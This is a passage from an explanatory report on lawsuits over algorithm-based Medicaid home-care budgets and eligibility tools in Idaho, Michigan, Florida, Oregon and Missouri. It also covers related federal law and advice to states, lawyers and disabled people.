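By then the department had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale, after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments. The scale rates 49 items from 0 to 4 for the type of support a person needs, how often they need it and how long it takes each day. In late 2021 the lawyers asked for participants to have access to the user's manual, but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused.

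The department asked the court to let it withhold the manual, arguing that participants would already get their ratings, the scoring key and an explanation of the budget. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho denied the request in August 2023. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order*, she explained that only the manual set out what assessors should consider when scoring an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, the assessment would remain a "black box", and a participant could see a rating but could not show that the assessor had reached it improperly.

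Dale's ruling did not require the department to release the manual to everyone. She suggested giving all or part of it to people facing a cut, or providing them with independent assessors who knew the manual and could testify. Lutz reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) that the state could also look for another assessment. The publisher's position was harder to understand, because it sold the manual on its website. It had a policy on buyers' qualifications but did not ask buyers on the site to certify that they met it.

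The department had warned that if it lost, "the entire process of this settlement will have to start over", Winmill wrote in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024). He let Dale's ruling stand, and the warning proved correct. The publisher had already declined to renew its contract during the dispute, and it would not work with Idaho on the court's terms.

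The ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023) reported that 20 states and Washington, D.C., used the scale. Dale's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but lawyers can make the same argument wherever a state uses the scale to cut someone's budget and withholds the manual.

In November 2024 Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out the settlement and reports to the judge. The expert is Ruby Moore, who runs a disability advocacy office in Georgia, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

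Winmill held the department in civil contempt in March 2025. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), he accepted that the department had reasonably chosen the Supports Intensity Scale and that nobody had foreseen the fight over the manual. He objected to an earlier delay. Idaho had taken extra federal money during the pandemic, and federal officials said this required it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The department decided to wait until that condition expired in 2024, without looking for money to run both or asking him to move the deadline.

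Winmill called it a close decision and ordered a mild penalty, one year of the plaintiffs' legal fees for monitoring the settlement. The plaintiffs had also asked him to base budgets on the services in each person's approved plan and to use the old tool only for people who chose it. He refused because he was persuaded that the change would need federal and legislative approval and would delay a permanent replacement. He wrote that he had learned, after 13 years on the case, that federal courts "aren't at their best" supervising agreements like this one.

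The old tool was still in use at that point, nine years after he had found that it violated due process. The guarantee of a past budget protects longtime participants from the tool's worst effects, but it presumably does less for people who joined after 2011, because they have no budget from before the tool.

In September 2025, Idaho Medicaid held public sessions on choosing another assessment. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) described the department as "back to square one" and still looking for a model, and attributed this to a court order to find a completely different one. This explanation omits the publisher's role, since Dale had offered ways to keep the Supports Intensity Scale.

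The delay has since cost care providers money. In 2022 lawmakers raised payments for residential habilitation, the daily support that helps disabled people live in their own homes, partly to pay for services planned around the new tool. In 2026 they reversed part of that increase by cutting $21.8 million starting July 1, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowers the rates by 10%. The bill's supporters replied that rates would still be 33% higher than four years before, but Jodi New, who owns one of the companies providing this support, said any further cut would probably force it to close.

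## Other states' cases and the report's advice

The courts in Arkansas and Idaho required better notices, public comment and sounder data, but they did not decide how much care a state must provide to keep a disabled person out of an institution. The integration mandate bears more directly on that question. Plaintiffs in Florida, Oregon, Idaho and Michigan relied on it when their states changed how they set care hours or budgets, and each case turned out differently.

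### The integration claim

In the 1990s Georgia kept Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, two women with intellectual disabilities, in locked psychiatric wards, although their doctors agreed they could live in the community. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) the Supreme Court held that such "unjustified isolation" is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A state must provide community care if its own professionals consider that care appropriate, the person does not object, and the state can reasonably accommodate it given its resources and the needs of other disabled people.

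The last condition lets a state argue that it cannot afford more. Brown and colleagues make the ruling sound stricter by quoting Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as saying that segregation "cannot be justified by a lack of funding". According to their footnote, those words come from the lower court, whose decision Ginsburg was describing. Ginsburg wrote that a state's responsibility "is not boundless", a line that Judge Winmill later quoted against the Idaho plaintiffs.

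Curtis and Wilson were already in an institution, whereas most people who lose home care hours are still at home. Federal appeals courts extended *Olmstead* to people living at home, beginning with a 2003 decision about Oklahoma, so they can sue without first entering a nursing facility. Under the version of the rule that applies in Idaho and Oregon, a person has to show that the state's action creates a "serious risk of institutionalization". A person can meet this standard by showing that losing services would make their health decline until they eventually needed an institution, even if the move is not imminent.

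In Florida, the plaintiffs in *Brandy C. v. Palmer* feared that a new budget algorithm would cut their care far enough to put them at risk. A federal judge ruled for the state in 2018, finding the risk too speculative because nobody had yet lost benefits or was likely to lose them.

The Oregon plaintiffs in *C.S. v. Saiki* said that the state's needs assessment contained an undisclosed formula that set hours of care automatically, and that people whose needs had stayed the same or grown were losing care. According to Brown and colleagues, the plaintiffs argued that people would end up stuck at home or have to move to a group home to get enough help. The court put this claim on hold while the two sides worked on improving the assessment.

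In Idaho, 16 people brought individual integration claims alongside the class action. They asked Winmill to rule that any budget-driven cut to medically necessary services creates a serious risk. He refused in 2016 because that would have required Idaho to ignore its budget, but he did not rule for the state either. Some of the plaintiffs needed help around the clock and others were fairly independent, so the risk depended on each person's disability and on what other services were available. His own injunction had also restored their budgets, so he would have had to guess the size of any future cut.

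The Florida and Idaho decisions leave plaintiffs with a timing problem. If they sue before a cut, a judge may call the harm speculative, and if a judge blocks the cut early, they may lack the evidence to prove how it would have harmed them.

### Michigan: the same hours, less care

Washtenaw County, Michigan, cut home care budgets in 2015 without reducing anyone's authorized hours. Brown explained the change in *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights*, a 2021 essay for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF). The county multiplied each person's hours by a fixed rate. Before 2015, the resulting sum paid only for care workers' time, and people could bill separately for costs such as transportation and workers' compensation insurance. From 2015, the same sum had to cover those costs too.

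Suppose a person has 40 hours of care a week at $20 an hour, or $800, and $100 of other costs. Under the old method, the full $800 went to care workers. Under the new one, $700 is left for them, enough for 35 hours at the old wage or 40 hours at $17.50. The county told people in its notice that the change "may reduce the amount you can pay your staff".

Lower pay made workers harder to find. Cory Schneider came to rely on his aging grandparents for 75 hours of care a week. Kevin Wiesner's guardian had to stay with him for at least 40 hours a week, could not work outside the home and risked losing the house.

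Five people with developmental disabilities took part in the lawsuit, *Waskul v. Washtenaw County Community Mental Health*. A trial judge dismissed it in March 2019, but the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit revived it on October 29, 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Waskul v. Washtenaw Community Mental Health* (2022). The appeals court accepted that either a serious risk of institutionalization or unjustified isolation at home could violate the integration mandate. Including isolation at home matters to people who will probably never enter an institution but can no longer pay anyone to take them out of the house.

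Brown's first lesson for advocates was to look for policy decisions inside technical changes. The county had presented a new budgeting method, but it reduced the care people could buy, and Brown wanted accountable officials to make such decisions in public. The second lesson was that courts can consider how a change affects people's lives even if the official number of hours stays the same. A state that cuts budgets this way may be breaking the law.

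The essay overstates the case in places. Brown wrote at one point that the court had found the cuts severe enough to violate the plaintiffs' rights, but later explained correctly that the court had only found their claim plausible enough to proceed. Brown also described the hours as the output of an algorithm. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Waskul v. Washtenaw County Community Mental Health* (2025), the hours came from a planning process involving the disabled person and the local agency, and the only formula was the multiplication. *Waskul* is therefore weak evidence about automated assessments, but it is a good example of how an accounting change can cut care.

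The plaintiffs settled with the state in December 2023, and Judge Linda Parker approved the agreement a year later. The state promised $31 an hour through September 2029 to everyone in the same Medicaid waiver who hires their own care workers. That was 52% more than Washtenaw County had been paying, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Court Approves Settlement Giving Over $100M in Additional Medicaid Funding for Michiganders* (2025). Providers with their own staff objected that they would lose workers to the better-paid jobs, but Parker thought this was speculative. Raising pay for everyone would have cost $207.8 million, compared with $22.1 million for the settlement.

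The statewide rate had conditions, and several of the regional agencies that manage the money, including Washtenaw's, refused to sign the contracts it required. If the conditions were not met by June 1, 2025, or a later agreed date, the state had to build each budget item by item, with separate amounts for wages, transportation and activities. This fallback undoes the 2015 change more directly than the main remedy, under which the $31 still has to cover all costs. MDHHS's *2025 Medicaid Policy Bulletins* (2025) includes new policy on budgets for this group, issued in August 2025. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the fallback took effect.

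The settlement also improved appeals. Under Parker's accompanying order, an administrative judge can require a specific budget, which Idaho's hearing officers could not do, although the state may keep the final decision. The order left the claims against the local agencies on hold.

### Changes in federal law

The serious-risk rule no longer applies everywhere, so whether a person can use it in 2026 depends on where they live. In *United States v. Mississippi* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that a risk of institutionalization alone is not discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. That ruling binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. *Waskul* supports the rule in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. In 2024, Texas and 16 other states sued over a federal disability regulation that includes the serious-risk test.

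The Supreme Court has also made it harder to sue under the Medicaid Act. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (June 2025), it ruled 6–3 that patients could not sue state officials to enforce a provision letting patients choose any qualified provider. The majority reasoned that laws giving states money on certain conditions rarely create rights that individuals can enforce, and do so only when Congress clearly says they do.

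*Medina* did not decide whether people can enforce the other Medicaid provisions that home care plaintiffs use, such as the duty to provide services promptly. But states can now use its reasoning against claims under those provisions, including claims like those in *Waskul*. Brown and colleagues had advised lawyers to base due process claims on both the Constitution and the Medicaid Act, and the Constitution is now the safer basis. *Medina* does not affect integration claims, which rest on a different statute, or rulemaking claims under state law.

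### Advice to states

Brown and colleagues want states to invite public comment before they buy or deploy a tool. Comments can expose problems before anyone loses care, and the process makes an agency explain its goals and how it will check the results. If the agency ignores a serious objection, the written record can later help plaintiffs show that it acted arbitrarily.

The report mostly frames this as obeying the law on rulemaking, but obeying that law would achieve little in some states. Parker noted in *Waskul* that Michigan lets its health department set Medicaid policy without notice-and-comment rulemaking. In such a state, the public could comment only if the agency chose to ask.

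Missouri's experience supports the advice. In *Comments on Medicaid administration technology*, Paul and Weil write that the state published a proposed eligibility algorithm in late 2018. Advocates applied it to data on people already receiving care and projected that 66% would no longer qualify. Elsewhere, Paul and Weil describe the 66% more loosely, as people who might lose some or all of their benefits. Missouri paused the rollout in 2021, and nobody had lost benefits because of the algorithm when Paul and Weil wrote. Unlike people in Arkansas, who discovered the problem when they lost care, Missouri's advocates found it by testing the published formula on existing data.

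The next piece of advice is that a state's contract should secure the right to examine a tool and to disclose how it works and what data it uses. States differ on whether they own software they pay for or only license it, so an agency without these terms may be unable to give people the explanation that due process requires. Idaho's fight over a withheld manual shows how expensive that can become. Paul and Weil would go further and tie vendors' payments to evidence that the system works.

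Brown and colleagues also tell states to use large, representative data sets, test tools before using them and audit them regularly, because costs change and old data become misleading. The tests should check whether people get the care they individually need, whether anyone is at risk of being institutionalized and whether the tool discriminates. But the report doesn't set a standard for failure. Idaho's staff expected that up to 15% of budgets might be too low. An auditor who followed this advice could find the same error rate and still not know whether the state should stop using the tool.

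Finally, states should explain each decision before it takes effect, including how the algorithm works, how the state applied it to the person's answers and which factors decided the result. People whose disabilities make an appeal difficult should get help with it. Most of the courts required less, but the report is right to recommend both general and individual explanations, because a person needs both to see which other answers would have changed the result.

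### Advice to lawyers

The report advises lawyers to follow their clients' lead, since clients know what a cut has done to their lives and should decide how much of that becomes public. It also recommends working with technical experts, including disabled experts. In Idaho, each side relied on its own expert in the dispute over how to repair the budget tool.

Lawyers should also look for other people with the same problem, through legal aid offices, law school clinics or online disability groups, because a single unexplained cut may look like a clerical error. The Idaho class action began after Ritchie Eppink of the ACLU received many calls from people who had lost benefits and did not know why.

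Brown and colleagues recommend going to the press and legislators as well as to court, because court victories are often late and temporary. Public pressure accounted for much of the success in Arkansas.

Public records requests may be the most useful suggestion for a lawyer who has not yet sued. Federal law and some state laws treat software as a record that the public can request, and some limit an agency's ability to avoid disclosure by contracting with a vendor. A request can therefore produce a formula that would otherwise become available only in discovery. Anyone can then use the formula, which is not true of material released under a protective order.

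Lawyers starting now have more resources than those who brought the first cases. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub keeps a library describing benefit cuts caused by technology and what people did about them, according to Upturn's *Public Benefits*.

### Advice to disabled people and their families

Anyone whose benefits have been cut should save letters and emails and write down what officials say on the phone, because an appeal or lawsuit may depend on it. The report lists places to get free legal help: legal aid, law school clinics, volunteer lawyers' programs and each state's protection and advocacy organization, which represents people with disabilities.

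The report also encourages people to speak at council meetings and agency listening sessions, write to newspapers and contact legislators. A message to a legislator should explain who the writer is, why the issue matters to them and what they want done. Self-advocacy groups such as People First and ADAPT can help with individual cases and campaigns, and relatives can join family organizations such as The Arc.

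The list leaves out the most urgent step, which is to appeal quickly and ask for care to continue during the appeal. In Arkansas a person had ten days to do this. Someone who spends those days looking for a lawyer may lose care they had a right to keep until the hearing. The list should also include asking for a copy of the completed assessment, since a wrong answer on it can be the only reason for a cut.

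Research on how people come to challenge automated decisions supports the advice to keep records. In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Gules-Guctas (2023) found that redress depended on whether people persisted when they could not tell what had caused the decision, and on whether they could bring due process claims. People tended to see the automated result as an anomaly because it contradicted their earlier experience. This suggests that the lawsuits and the advice do little for new applicants. A new applicant who gets 20 hours has no earlier award to compare it with and may never suspect that the formula is wrong.

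### Whether better tools would be enough

The later study of 71 court dockets mostly supports the advice to states. Gules-Guctas examined federal and state disputes over disability, unemployment and food benefits, and found that errors arose when agencies translated legal requirements into computer logic. Gules-Guctas proposes coordinated legal, organizational and technical oversight instead of fixing problems after they occur. An audit by statisticians alone would not be enough, because they could confirm that a program runs as designed without noticing that the design departs from the law.

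Osman and colleagues argue that the algorithms that decide who qualifies for home care are political and budgetary tools. Home care was supposed to save money, which it could do only if states kept its costs down and limited it to people who would otherwise be in an institution. If a formula exists to cap spending, better data will make it more consistent but won't make the care adequate.

Washington, D.C., and Missouri use the same 236-question assessment, but each has wide discretion over which questions count toward eligibility. According to Paul and Weil, Washington counts 32 of the questions, none of them from the section on cognition. Missouri's proposal counted five of the ten cognition questions, and one possible answer was enough by itself to qualify a person. Someone with dementia who can still wash and dress could qualify under Missouri's proposal but be turned away in Washington.

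These examples concern eligibility, but the argument also applies to hours and budgets. Idaho calculated its prices from past payments, so even with perfect records, its formula would have predicted what the state used to spend on people with similar answers, which may be less than they needed. The representative data recommended in the 2020 report would not solve this problem, and an audit that compares budgets with past spending would not detect it. States would have to compare the formula's results with an independent judgment of what each person needs.

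They may be reluctant to do that. The 2025 federal budget law, H.R. 1, reduces federal Medicaid funding, which gives states another reason to limit optional services such as home care. Upturn's position still allows for some improvement. The notice for its webinar, AUCD's *State's use of automated eligibility determinations for Medicaid HCBS* (2026), states that no algorithm can be "good" or "fair", but that some are less harmful than others. On that view, publishing and testing a formula, as Missouri did, is still worthwhile even if the budget behind it is too small.
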